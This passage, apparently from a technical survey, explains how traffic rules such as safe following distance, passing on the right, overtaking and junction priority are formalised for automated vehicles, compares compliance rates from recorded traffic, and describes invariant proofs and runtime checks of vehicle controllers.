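Rizaldi and colleagues tried their proven safe-distance checker on US Department of Transportation recordings of Highway 101. The recordings cover 45 minutes of traffic on a five-lane stretch about 640 metres long, with ten readings per second for each vehicle. They include positions, speeds and vehicle lengths but not braking strengths, so Rizaldi and colleagues took these from tyre friction values that experts use to reconstruct accidents. This gave 7.84 m/s² for cars, 7.35 for motorcycles and 6.86 for lorries and buses. They set the reaction time to zero.

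The checker passed 99.74 per cent of 3,915,006 data points. It took 169 seconds on a single computer, or about 43 microseconds per point. The data cover about 109 hours of driving, so the checker ran roughly 2,300 times faster than real time. The other checker, which looks for a moment of contact instead of using the formula, passed the same percentage but took 1,068 seconds.

Even slower checkers are fast enough for use on the road. Yu and colleagues installed a monitor for several Chinese traffic rules in a self-driving commercial vehicle, where each calculation took about 1.3 milliseconds. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) reports times well under a millisecond for a single rule, even though its program predicts several possible futures and gives a verdict on each. According to Manas and colleagues, developers mostly use lighter programs than the formally verified checkers.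 Speed does not seem to make lighter programs necessary, since the verified checker took only 43 microseconds.

These timings support the view that checking a finished rule takes little time, but they leave out much of the work. The American dataset already recorded which vehicle was ahead of which. An automated vehicle has to work this out from its sensors before a checker can start, and for R_G1 it must also recognise the lane markings and the start of a cut-in. Each vehicle's braking strength was estimated, not measured.

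### Thousands of vehicles on German motorways

The recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues used were each only several seconds long, and most came from highD, a set of drone recordings. They evaluated R_G1 and seven other rules. The share of vehicles that complied was:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance (R_G1) | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
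| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No overtaking on the right | 99.17% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| No stopping; no turning or reversing; emergency lane | 100% each |
| All rules evaluated | 36.56% |

We can learn little about the drivers from the perfect scores, because nobody stopped or turned round in these recordings and no situation arose in which a driver failed to form an emergency lane. The scores also show that the formulas raised no false alarms in these recordings.

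The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule. If the percentages all refer to the same vehicles, hardly any vehicle broke two rules, so the drivers who followed too closely were mostly not the ones who drove too fast, perhaps because a driver stuck behind another car cannot go faster than it does. The low share of vehicles that obeyed every rule therefore comes from many vehicles breaking one rule each.

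The short recordings could have made measured compliance with R_G1 too low or too high. The ego vehicle would probably get no exemption for a cut-in that started before the recording, because the checker would not detect its start. If a cut-in occurred in the last three seconds of the recording, the ego vehicle would pass whether or not it later restored the distance.

### Why 99.74 and 62.92 per cent are not comparable

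The evaluations counted different things, applied different rules and used recordings of different traffic, so they don't show that American drivers keep their distance better than German ones. A third evaluation, by Esterle and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of these differences. They used recordings of motorway merges in Germany and China, took the distance formula and braking values from Rizaldi and colleagues, and added a reaction time of one second.

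| Evaluation | Unit counted | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, US-101 | Single readings | 0 s | 99.74% complied |
| Esterle and colleagues, merges | Share of time | 1 s | About 92% complied in Germany, 96% in China |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, German motorways | Whole vehicles | 0.3 s | 62.92% complied |

Compliance rates can differ greatly depending on whether they count readings or vehicles. If 100 vehicles contribute 100 readings each and 26 of the 10,000 readings are violations, 99.74 per cent of readings comply. The share of vehicles with no violations is 99 per cent if one vehicle caused all 26, but 74 per cent if 26 vehicles caused one each.

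Esterle and colleagues found a similar effect with their rule that a driver changing lanes must leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind. About one lane change in four broke the rule, but violations made up only a tiny share of the whole recording because each lane change counted for a single instant. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second would think that drivers hardly ever break the rule.

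The reaction time matters just as much. With a reaction time of zero, the American checker could fail a car only if that car was faster than the vehicle ahead or had weaker brakes, so it would have passed most tailgating. Esterle and colleagues found far more violations than Rizaldi and colleagues and attribute the difference to the reaction time they added.

The traffic also differed. Judging by the number of American data points, about 145 vehicles were on the stretch at any moment, or one every 22 metres in each lane. Traffic this dense is usually slow, and all the vehicles have to travel at similar speeds. On a German motorway, a fast car may come up behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, and the required gap grows quickly with the difference in speed.

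### Measurement errors and failed checks

All the figures so far assume exact measurements. Suppose that in the two cut-in drives the sensors measure each speed only to within 0.1 m/s. That error changes each vehicle's calculated stopping distance by about 0.3 metres, so the required gap is uncertain by about 0.6 metres in either direction. At 3.1 seconds, the first vehicle had 0.44 metres to spare and the second was 0.16 metres short, so either verdict could be wrong.

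To see how much this matters, Rizaldi and colleagues gave the American data to the version of their checker that accepts ranges instead of exact values. They assumed three different errors:

| Assumed error | Share passed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.74% |
| 1/128 | 99.05% |
| 1/32 | 97.48% |
| 1/8 | 90.92% |

If these errors are in metres and metres per second, the largest position error is 12.5 centimetres. The traffic is the same in every row, and only how much the checker could prove changes. In the last row, it rejected about 9 per cent of the points, although nearly all of them comply if the recorded values are right.

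Some of these points fail because the ranges include an unsafe combination of values. Others fail because the checker cannot determine which of two values is larger. For example, if the two vehicles' speed ranges overlap, either vehicle could be the faster one, so the checker cannot determine which formula applies.

A failed check therefore means something different in each version. About 10,000 of the American readings failed the exact version, and each failure means that the cars would have collided in an emergency, which may never have happened. In the version with ranges, a failed check means only that the checker could not prove compliance, so the car may still have complied.

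Whether a checker should err towards reporting violations or missing them depends on its use. A planner can treat every doubtful gap as too small, since this leads only to some unnecessary caution. Manas and colleagues describe monitors of this kind, which reject a planned path before the vehicle drives it. Someone who wants to fine a driver can report a violation only if every value within the measurement error would break the rule, so a gap that a planner rejects may not justify a fine. Yu and colleagues designed their monitor for government supervision, so it tolerates fewer false accusations than missed violations.

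### When many drivers fail

If a large share of human drivers breaks a formal rule, the drivers may be careless, the rule may be too strict, or the formula may contain a mistake. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100 per cent probably means the formula is wrong. Rates of 25 or 40 per cent are harder to interpret.

In France, the formula cannot be the problem, because two seconds is the legal rule itself. The ministry reported that one driver in four broke this rule, and more than half did in dense traffic, but it did not regard these rates as a reason to relax the rule. In its 2007 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 129*, it pointed out that gaps of less than one second had become rarer between 2002 and 2004, and that driving lessons and tests covered the subject. It also reported that in dense traffic the shortest gaps occurred on ordinary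 main roads outside towns, not on motorways.

Yu and colleagues think the behaviour of most drivers should carry more weight. They argue that where the law is vague, people will not accept a penalty based on a threshold that most drivers fail to meet. They therefore derive thresholds from recorded traffic, on the principles that a manoeuvre should not lead to a crash and should not make other drivers brake or steer noticeably.

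Learning a rule from behaviour can turn a widespread bad habit into the standard. In dense French traffic, the typical driver breaks the two-second rule, so a threshold based on the typical driver would be shorter than the law allows. The two principles limit this danger for lane changes, where one can see whether the driver behind had to brake. They help less with following distance, because a driver who follows too closely may disturb nobody for years, until the car ahead brakes hard.

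R_G1 can also be compared with advice to human drivers. In *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, Arechiga (2019) wrote a set of driving rules and offered preliminary evidence that they were no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe driving. R_G1 is far less restrictive than such guidelines when both vehicles travel at the same speed. At 30 m/s it requires 11 metres, a time gap of about 0.4 seconds, while German fines begin at 0.9 seconds. A driver who fails R_G1 at equal speeds is therefore also dangerously close by German standards.

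This makes it surprising that 37 per cent of the German vehicles failed. Differences in speed may explain much of this. If the ego vehicle travels at 40 m/s behind a car at 30 m/s, R_G1 requires 49 metres instead of 11. A driver who approaches a slower car and moves out to overtake at the last moment will break the rule briefly, even if she never meant to follow it. This may be dangerous, since she depends on the next lane staying free, but it is different from tailgating, and a single compliance rate cannot distinguish the two. To find out whether the rule or the drivers should change, an analyst would need the speed difference, margin and duration of each violation.

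### Measurements on automated vehicles

Nobody seems to have published how much of the time automated vehicles on public roads obey a formal following-distance rule. Recent studies have measured related things, and most suggest that keeping a distance is one of these vehicles' easier tasks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation. The system had no collisions in 40 car-following situations, each run three times. On a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, it was ultra-conservative in every case while cruising or slowing down behind another vehicle. It also overreacted to 81 per cent of cut-ins. It would probably comply with a following-distance rule very well, yet it failed 8 of the 14 skills tested, and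 in simulated city traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, installed a compliance monitor in 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition. The vehicles drove on real roads with virtual traffic that the organisers had designed to provoke violations. The two main kinds of failure were crossing lane markings illegally, which 85 per cent of the systems did, and failing to give way, which more than half did. The figures count systems that committed a violation in deliberately difficult situations, so they don't show how often the systems would break the law in ordinary traffic.

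R_G1 is now also used to evaluate automated driving in simulation. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions and a separate program checks whether they are safe. This system kept the safe distance much more reliably than an earlier one without such a check, and it did best when the check included the formal traffic rules. But it also made more emergency stops and covered less distance, particularly in dense traffic.

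Crash statistics from public roads don't show whether a car keeps the required following distance. The American insurers' research institute IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers in the same areas and years, but that could be because they kept longer gaps, reacted faster or both. A car that brakes within a fraction of a second might regularly follow closer than a two-second rule allows and still not hit anything.

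Researchers could calculate compliance from the trajectories that Waymo has published, but these may not be accurate enough. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the time between successive vehicles leaving a queue at a traffic light in Waymo's data and in separate recordings from the same year. The automated cars appeared noticeably more cautious in Waymo's data, so the dataset may record their movements inaccurately or reflect an outdated version of the software. A compliance rate calculated from it could therefore be inaccurate or out of date.

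*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than ordinary ones. In one field experiment, participants also accepted smaller gaps, and the researchers concluded that they were taking advantage of the automated car's defensive driving. If this is common, automated vehicles will need the three-second exemption more often than human drivers do, and whether they comply with the rule will depend partly on how other people drive around them.

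Compliance rates can change even when people drive the same way. In a driving-simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that human drivers spent 28.5 per cent of their following time at short gaps when there were few automated trucks, but 18.1 per cent when there were many. Drivers left more room behind trucks than behind cars, so the share fell because they were following trucks more often, not because they had become more careful.

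## Proving that a vehicle will keep the rule

Passing a check on one recorded drive does not show that a vehicle will keep the rule on the next, when the lead vehicle may brake at a different moment. Recording enough drives to show this is impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that verifying a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, which engineers would have to repeat after every change to the planning software. Even then, a vehicle that causes one such accident per billion hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a billion hours without any.

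A proof can cover every drive that its model allows. For following distance, the model must specify how hard the ego vehicle can accelerate and brake, what the road is like, and what the other drivers might do. Without limits on the other drivers' behaviour, it would be impossible to prove the vehicle safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. No braking or steering can guarantee that none of them hits it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay off the road.

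The theorem of Rizaldi and colleagues covers a single emergency, in which both vehicles brake fully from a given moment. A proof about a whole drive must also include the controller, the software that repeatedly decides whether to accelerate or brake.

### An invariant for the following distance

The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the system can make false. If the invariant also rules out a collision, none can occur, however long the drive lasts.

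For following distance, the invariant is that the gap d exceeds the difference in stopping distances:

d > v<sub>e</sub>²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2b<sub>l</sub>).

Here b<sub>e</sub> is the braking the ego vehicle can always achieve, and b<sub>l</sub> is the hardest braking the lead vehicle might apply. As in RSS, the proof assumes that b<sub>e</sub> is no larger than b<sub>l</sub>, so the simple difference is enough to detect any collision midway through braking.

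To see why braking preserves the invariant, call the amount by which the gap exceeds the required distance the margin. If a<sub>e</sub> and a<sub>l</sub> are the two vehicles' accelerations, negative when they brake, the margin changes at the rate

v<sub>l</sub>(1 + a<sub>l</sub>/b<sub>l</sub>) − v<sub>e</sub>(1 + a<sub>e</sub>/b<sub>e</sub>).

The first term is never negative, because the lead vehicle brakes by at most b<sub>l</sub>. If the ego vehicle brakes by at least b<sub>e</sub>, the second bracket is zero or negative, so subtracting the second term cannot reduce the margin either. The margin therefore never shrinks while the ego vehicle brakes at least this hard.

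It can shrink while the ego vehicle accelerates. A controller decides only once per control cycle, say every T = 0.1 seconds, so it has to allow for everything that could happen before its next decision. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates by its maximum a for the whole cycle while the lead vehicle brakes fully. The invariant will still hold at the end if, at the start,

d > v<sub>e</sub>²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2b<sub>l</sub>) + (1 + a/b<sub>e</sub>)(v<sub>e</sub>T + ½aT²).

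The added term grows with T, so a gap large enough for the whole cycle is also large enough at every moment within it. A controller that accelerates only under this condition, and otherwise brakes, preserves the invariant. Multiplying out the brackets gives the RSS minimum following distance, with the length of the control cycle as the reaction time.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 61 metres, and take the illustrative RSS values of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 4 and 8 m/s² for braking. The invariant requires 56.25 metres. Accelerating requires another 1.5 × 3.01 = 4.515 metres, or 60.765 in total, so the controller may accelerate. At that moment, the lead vehicle starts to brake as hard as the model allows.

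| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Invariant requires (m) | Margin (m) | Controller may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 61.000 | 56.250 | 4.750 | accelerate |
| 0.1 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 60.950 | 60.715 | 0.235 | only brake |
| 0.2 | 29.8 | 28.4 | 60.830 | 60.595 | 0.235 | only brake |

The single cycle of acceleration uses up most of the margin. After that, the margin stays at 23.5 centimetres, which is also the distance between the vehicles when both have stopped. With an initial gap of 60 metres, the invariant would have held but the condition for accelerating would not. If the controller had accelerated anyway, the ego vehicle would have needed another 76.5 centimetres to stop and would have hit the stationary lead vehicle at about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h).

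### Cruise control on a whole motorway

In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved with this invariant that cars under automatic cruise control do not collide. They wrote the system as a hybrid program, which alternates between instantaneous decisions by the controllers and continuous movement of the cars. Their logic has a notation for statements about every possible run of such a program, and their theorem for two cars is

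safely behind → [program] safely behind.

The square brackets mean "after every run of", so a follower that is safely behind at the start is still safely behind after any number of cycles, whatever the two controllers do. Loos and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid programs.

In the program, the follower may always brake, may choose any acceleration if the gap meets the condition above, and may stand still once it has stopped. The theorem holds whichever permitted acceleration the follower chooses. A manufacturer could therefore tune a controller for comfort or fuel consumption without a new proof, as long as the controller stays within these choices.

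With more cars, one might be trapped if the car ahead slows down while the car behind speeds up, and in a long line the reaction delays could add up until somebody crashes. Loos and colleagues proved that neither happens under their rule, because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever the cars ahead of it do. They then let cars appear in a lane and disappear from it, which is how a lane change looks to the other cars in that lane. In the model, a car may enter a lane only where it already has a safe distance in front and behind. It can't ask other cars to make room, because two merging cars might then give the same car opposite instructions, one to slow down and the other to speed up. The final theorem covers any number of cars and lanes.

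The premises are demanding:

- The lanes are straight, and an acceleration takes effect as soon as the controller sets it.
- Every car receives accurate information about the car ahead at least once per cycle.
- Every car can brake by at least b<sub>e</sub>, and none brakes harder than b<sub>l</sub>.
- Every car on the motorway starts at a safe distance and follows the same rules.

The theorem for two cars requires weaker assumptions. The lead car can have any acceleration within the physical limits, so a human could be driving it.

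In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) dropped the earlier premise about information for cars that receive it by radio. They called the premise infeasible because nobody can guarantee that a radio message ever arrives. In their system, the human driver takes over if no message arrives within a set time. They also derived a formula for the largest safe acceleration and proved that any larger value could lead to a collision. But they assumed that both cars brake equally hard, at 10 m/s² in their example. With messages every 0.1 seconds, their formula lets a car hold 30 m/s at 3 metres behind another. If the following car braked at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s², it would need about 59 metres. The proof is equally rigorous for both distances, so its value on the road depends on whether the braking figures are realistic.

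This proof needed 334 human interventions, although KeYmaera took only 24 seconds to run it on a laptop. The manual work is unavoidable in general, because no algorithm can decide every statement of this kind. A proof, like a rule, is quicker to check than to produce.

### The RSS argument for no collisions

RSS has a similar argument for traffic in which everyone follows its rules. The argument relies on what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the "proper response", the braking that RSS requires when the gap falls below the minimum. A vehicle that has stopped must also stay stopped while the gap is too small.

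The argument divides a drive into safe and dangerous periods. No collision can occur in a safe period, because the gap must first become too small. A dangerous period begins when the gap has just reached the minimum, which by definition leaves the vehicle behind enough room to react and stop. The period therefore ends with a sufficient gap or with that vehicle stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous period.

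On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. RSS requires them to respond in the direction that became unsafe last. For example, a car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind has to brake. If all cars always do this, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

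Besides universal compliance, the basic version of the proof assumes that all lanes run parallel, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. The proof also requires that a car's duties towards its various neighbours never conflict. If RSS required a car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

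The argument also assumes a limit on how hard the lead vehicle brakes, and the definition of the proper response makes this limit a duty. While the gap behind is too small, the lead vehicle must not brake harder than b<sub>l</sub>. If b<sub>l</sub> is 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² for a child breaks this rule if someone is tailgating her. A traffic court would be unlikely to hold her to that duty, so the argument holds only for drivers whose duties differ slightly from those of real drivers.

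Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the basic RSS rules precisely enough for a theorem prover and found some inconsistencies while doing so. They also examined nine programs for automatic verification and reported that none could express the properties to be proved.

### Verifying each manoeuvre while driving

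A proof made in advance has to cover every road and every traffic situation. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed an alternative in which the vehicle verifies each planned manoeuvre shortly before driving it, so the proof has to cover only the actual road and the vehicles nearby.

The program first computes every position that the other vehicles could reach. In the example, the lead vehicle is 61 metres ahead and travelling at 30 m/s. If it can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², its rear bumper will be between 105 and 125 metres from the ego vehicle's present position after two seconds, and between 117 and 197 metres after four.

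The program then looks for a fallback, a manoeuvre that starts where the next stretch of the plan ends and brings the vehicle to a safe state, such as a standstill in its lane. If both the stretch and the fallback avoid all positions that other road users could reach, the vehicle drives the stretch. If the program finds no such fallback in time, the vehicle carries out the previous fallback, which the program has already verified. The vehicle always has a verified fallback, and this too is an invariant.

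For simple following, the method gives the same answer as the formula. If the ego vehicle braked at 4 m/s² from the start, it would stop after 112.5 metres, and the lead vehicle can't stop before 117.25 metres. The difference of 4.75 metres is the margin in the first row of the table. The method is more useful where no short formula exists, such as on a bend with a car in the next lane that might move over. It also works with any planner, because it checks the planner's proposals regardless of how the planner found them.

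A drawback is that the reachable positions spread quickly. In the example, the lead vehicle's range grows from 20 metres after two seconds to 80 metres after four. If the program also allowed for every car swerving across the road, it would soon have no free space left to plan in. Pek and Althoff therefore include only movements that the traffic rules permit, so their guarantee is that the vehicle won't cause an accident as long as the others drive lawfully. This resembles the RSS guarantee.

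### Testing whether Autoware fits a proven model

A verified plan helps only if the vehicle follows it. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a controller that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines how far a proof about a simple model applies to this software.

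The real controller was too complicated to prove things about directly, so Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot, in which the vehicle may choose any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions. He used KeYmaera X, a newer theorem prover of the same family, to prove two properties of this model. The safety property is that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next target point, and that its speed is within set bounds when it is close to that point. The liveness property is that from any such state with the target still ahead, some sequence of commands will bring the vehicle to the target.

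Ishii then ran Autoware on 163 routes through a digital map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and one with more detailed physics. He cut the recordings into overlapping stretches, each leading to one target point, and checked whether Autoware's states and commands met the model's conditions. In the following results, a target counts as reached if the vehicle came within 0.2 metres of it and within 0.8 m/s of the planned speed.

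| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting state outside the model | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Ishii concludes from the second row that the monitoring is sound, since the vehicle reached its target whenever the conditions held. The roughly 2,000 stretches or more in each simulator are good evidence for this, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, because the liveness theorem shows only that suitable commands exist and Autoware may not choose them.

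In the detailed simulator, more than a fifth of the stretches were outside the proven model at some point, so the theorem did not apply to them. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres instead of 20, only 43.7 per cent met the conditions and reached the target. These figures exclude 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, which produced no log after planning or control failures.

The study does not cover following distance, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. The model also limits acceleration and braking to 1.5 m/s², so it excludes emergency braking. But the measured accuracy matters when verifying a planned following manoeuvre, because a car travelling 0.8 m/s faster than its planned 50 km/h needs nearly 3 metres more to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

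### Where the model and the road differ

All these proofs are about models. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about both RSS and the cruise-control proof. Safety follows if the vehicle behind brakes as assumed, but someone still has to show that a real vehicle will brake that way in all weathers, on all roads and in any state of repair. The difficulty of showing this is one reason researchers dispute whether anyone can call a car provably safe.

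**Perception.** In 2011, Loos and colleagues assumed that measurements were accurate and left sensor errors to future work. A controller can allow for small errors if their maximum size is known. In the example, if the measured gap may be wrong by up to 1 metre and the lead vehicle's measured speed by up to 0.5 m/s, a controller that assumes the worst of both needs 63.6 metres before it may accelerate, instead of 60.8. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and colleagues determine which perception errors a controller can tolerate, then test how reliably the perception software stays within that limit. The result about the controller is an exact proof, but the claim about the perception software is statistical. Adding about 3 metres to the gap does not help if the software fails to detect a vehicle at all.

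Researchers at MIT led by Daniel Jackson proposed a different approach, called certified control. The main software has to justify each action with a certificate, such as laser-scanner readings showing that the lane ahead is clear. A small separate program checks the certificate and brakes if it is invalid. Engineers need to verify only the small program, not the neural networks that interpret the scene. If the scanner supplies false readings, however, the certificate may be valid even though the lane is blocked.

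A controller that learns from experience may do things its designers did not foresee. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a way to limit such a controller to actions that have been proven safe. A tool called ModelPlex turns the proven model into two tests that run during the drive. The first checks whether the proof allows a proposed action; acceleration, for example, is allowed only if the gap is sufficient. The second checks whether the vehicle's actual movement fits the model's equations. As long as the movement fits, the learning software may choose only among the permitted actions, and the safety theorem applies regardless of what the software learns.

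If the vehicle's movement no longer fits the model, the theorem doesn't apply. The software may then choose any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that has turned out to be wrong. In a refined version, the software receives a reward for bringing the vehicle back to behaviour that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer report that this worked quickly in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

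A model can allow for brakes that are somewhat weaker than assumed. Fulton and Platzer include a disturbance that adds to or subtracts from the car's acceleration within fixed limits. For a car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s, a limit of 0.5 m/s², enough to cover a 5 per cent downhill slope, increases the worst-case stopping distance from 112.5 to 128.6 metres.

For larger deviations, one has to rely on the test of the vehicle's movement. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² should slow from 30 to 29.6 m/s in a tenth of a second, and if it is still doing 29.9, it fails the test. The test reveals weak brakes only once the car is braking, when the controller has already chosen a gap that assumes stronger ones. If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s, 37.5 more than planned. The warning is still useful for the rest of the journey, and a car that tested its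 brakes gently from time to time could get it earlier.

The motorway proof assumes that nobody enters a lane without leaving a safe distance to the car behind. With the illustrative values, a human driver who cuts in 8 metres ahead at equal speed leaves the ego vehicle about 48 metres short of the distance the invariant requires. The theorem then no longer applies, although braking is still the sensible reaction. RSS also requires a vehicle to try to compensate for other people's mistakes by braking or swerving, provided that it doesn't endanger anyone else, but this cannot guarantee success against every driver.

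Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest testing the assumptions directly. They wrote RSS rules in signal temporal logic so that existing tools can monitor recorded drives and search simulations for situations that break an assumption. In the recorded traffic they examined, human drivers rarely violated the rules if they were assumed to have fast reactions. Such tests can reveal a false assumption, but they cannot prove that an assumption holds on every road.

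## Translating the rest of the traffic code

Most road rules are harder to formalise than following distance because they depend more on how drivers affect one another, and they matter at least as much for safety. In Germany in 2019, following too closely caused 16.1 per cent of car accidents, mistakes about priority 17.6 per cent, and turning, reversing and joining traffic 18.9 per cent (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, 2022).

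Formalising these rules takes the same four steps as R_G1. In the process, an engineer has to replace an ordinary word with a number, and that choice can have consequences that are hard to foresee from the legal text.

### Passing on the right

German law generally forbids passing on the right on motorways. In their work on motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues restate the ban in plain language as a duty not to drive faster than any vehicle in the lanes to the left. They list exceptions for lanes on either side of a broad line and for cars on an access ramp. The ego vehicle may also pass traffic on the left that is queuing, moving slowly or congested, but at "only slightly higher speed".

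The formula needs a number for "slightly" and a definition of a queue. Maierhofer and colleagues allow a speed difference of less than 5.55 m/s, or about 20 km/h. A car counts as part of a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 60 km/h or less. Slow-moving traffic and congestion are defined the same way, but with limits of 30 and 10 km/h. Those lower limits don't affect this rule, because any car that meets them is also in a queue. They matter in other rules, such as the one that forbids stopping outside congestion.

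Suppose the left lane is moving at a steady 60 km/h. The ego vehicle may then pass at almost 80 km/h. If the left lane speeds up to 61 km/h, it no longer counts as a queue, and the ego vehicle may drive no faster than 61 km/h. A judge would probably see little difference between the two situations.

The definition also oddly excludes the first three cars in a queue, because they have too few cars ahead of them. An ego vehicle that slowly passes ten queuing cars on the right therefore complies while it is beside the last seven, but breaks the rule when it draws level with the third from the front.

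Maierhofer and colleagues list all these numbers as "user-defined parameters" and give no source for any single value. They cite a commentary on German traffic law for the rule as a whole, so the numbers may come from there, but a reader cannot tell whether 20 km/h has legal authority or is a researcher's estimate.

### Overtaking

Under § 5(4) StVO, a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following in that lane. She must return to the right "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the road user she has overtaken. Rizaldi and colleagues, who worked with legal scholars from Würzburg, interpret all of these duties in terms of safe distance:

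- □ (begin-overtaking → safe distance to the vehicle behind)
- □ (merging ↔ safe to return)
- □ (finish-overtaking → safe distance to the vehicle behind)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". Overtaking begins when the vehicle touches the lane line and finishes when it is completely back in its original lane.

Court decisions support this reading of "endanger", since they allow a driver to move left even if someone behind has to slow down, provided that person can do so safely. The reading fits the return to the right lane less well. According to the legal analysis, a returning driver must not force others to brake. But a car can satisfy the formula even if it returns at a safe distance and then slows down, forcing the driver behind to brake.

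Rizaldi and colleagues tried the formulas on one simulated manoeuvre. The ego vehicle starts at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) and overtakes a car travelling at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), while another car follows in the left lane at 16.7 m/s. They assumed a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s² for every vehicle. These are example values because, according to the legal analysis, no fixed value exists for the distance.

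Whether the manoeuvre is legal depends on these values. If the ego vehicle is still travelling at its initial speed when it reaches the line, the car behind needs a gap of 16.7 metres and has about 20. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car behind would need 25 metres, and the same manoeuvre would be illegal.

The simulated drive violated the formula for "as soon as possible". With the example values, a car at 40 km/h needs to stay only 1.4 metres behind one at 60 km/h, because the faster car would take much longer to stop. At a constant speed, the ego vehicle would be that far ahead after about 4.5 seconds. It began to return after 7.3 seconds, which most people would consider normal, but the formula required it to move in as soon as it was 1.4 metres ahead.

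The drive passed when Rizaldi and colleagues weakened the formula so that it only forbids returning too early. However, a driver who never left the fast lane would also satisfy the weaker formula, so it no longer includes the legal duty to return. To fix this, Rizaldi and colleagues suggest a logic with time limits. The rule could then require a return within a set number of seconds after it becomes safe, and someone would have to choose that number.

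### Giving way at junctions

At a German junction without signs or lights, a driver may enter ahead of a vehicle from the right only if she does not endanger it. Maierhofer and colleagues use the same condition in their formulas for priority signs and left turns, so its definition affects most of their junction rules. They define a conflict area where the two vehicles' paths cross, and the ego vehicle does not endanger the other if:

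- it leaves the area at least 1.0 second before the other vehicle enters
- it enters at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle has left
- it does not cause the other vehicle to brake while it is in the area itself.

No sensor can measure whether one driver caused another to brake. The formula therefore counts the ego vehicle as the cause whenever the other vehicle is within 15 metres and decelerating at 1 m/s² or more. A driver who slows for her own turn can meet this condition even if the ego vehicle has not affected her.

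The formula can also miss real interference. Suppose a driver with priority approaches at 50 km/h, sees the ego vehicle pull out and brakes at 4 m/s². After 14 metres she has slowed to 32 km/h and releases the brake, 16 metres from the ego vehicle. At that speed she needs another 1.8 seconds to reach it, so the ego vehicle can clear the junction more than a second before she arrives. The formula detects no danger, even though the ego vehicle should have waited and she had to brake firmly for it.

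The legal text that Maierhofer and colleagues quote requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and give way. Their formula is stricter. It requires a standstill of three seconds within one metre of the line, so a driver who stops for two seconds fails. About 90 per cent of vehicles in recordings of two German junctions complied with the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low, because most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign and could not have broken the rule. Most of those that failed rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

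These numbers, too, are "user-defined", although lawyers commented on the rules. The formalisation covers the order in which cars cross, but it leaves out many of the situations that make junctions difficult. It assumes a clear view and omits pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers.

### Choosing a formal language

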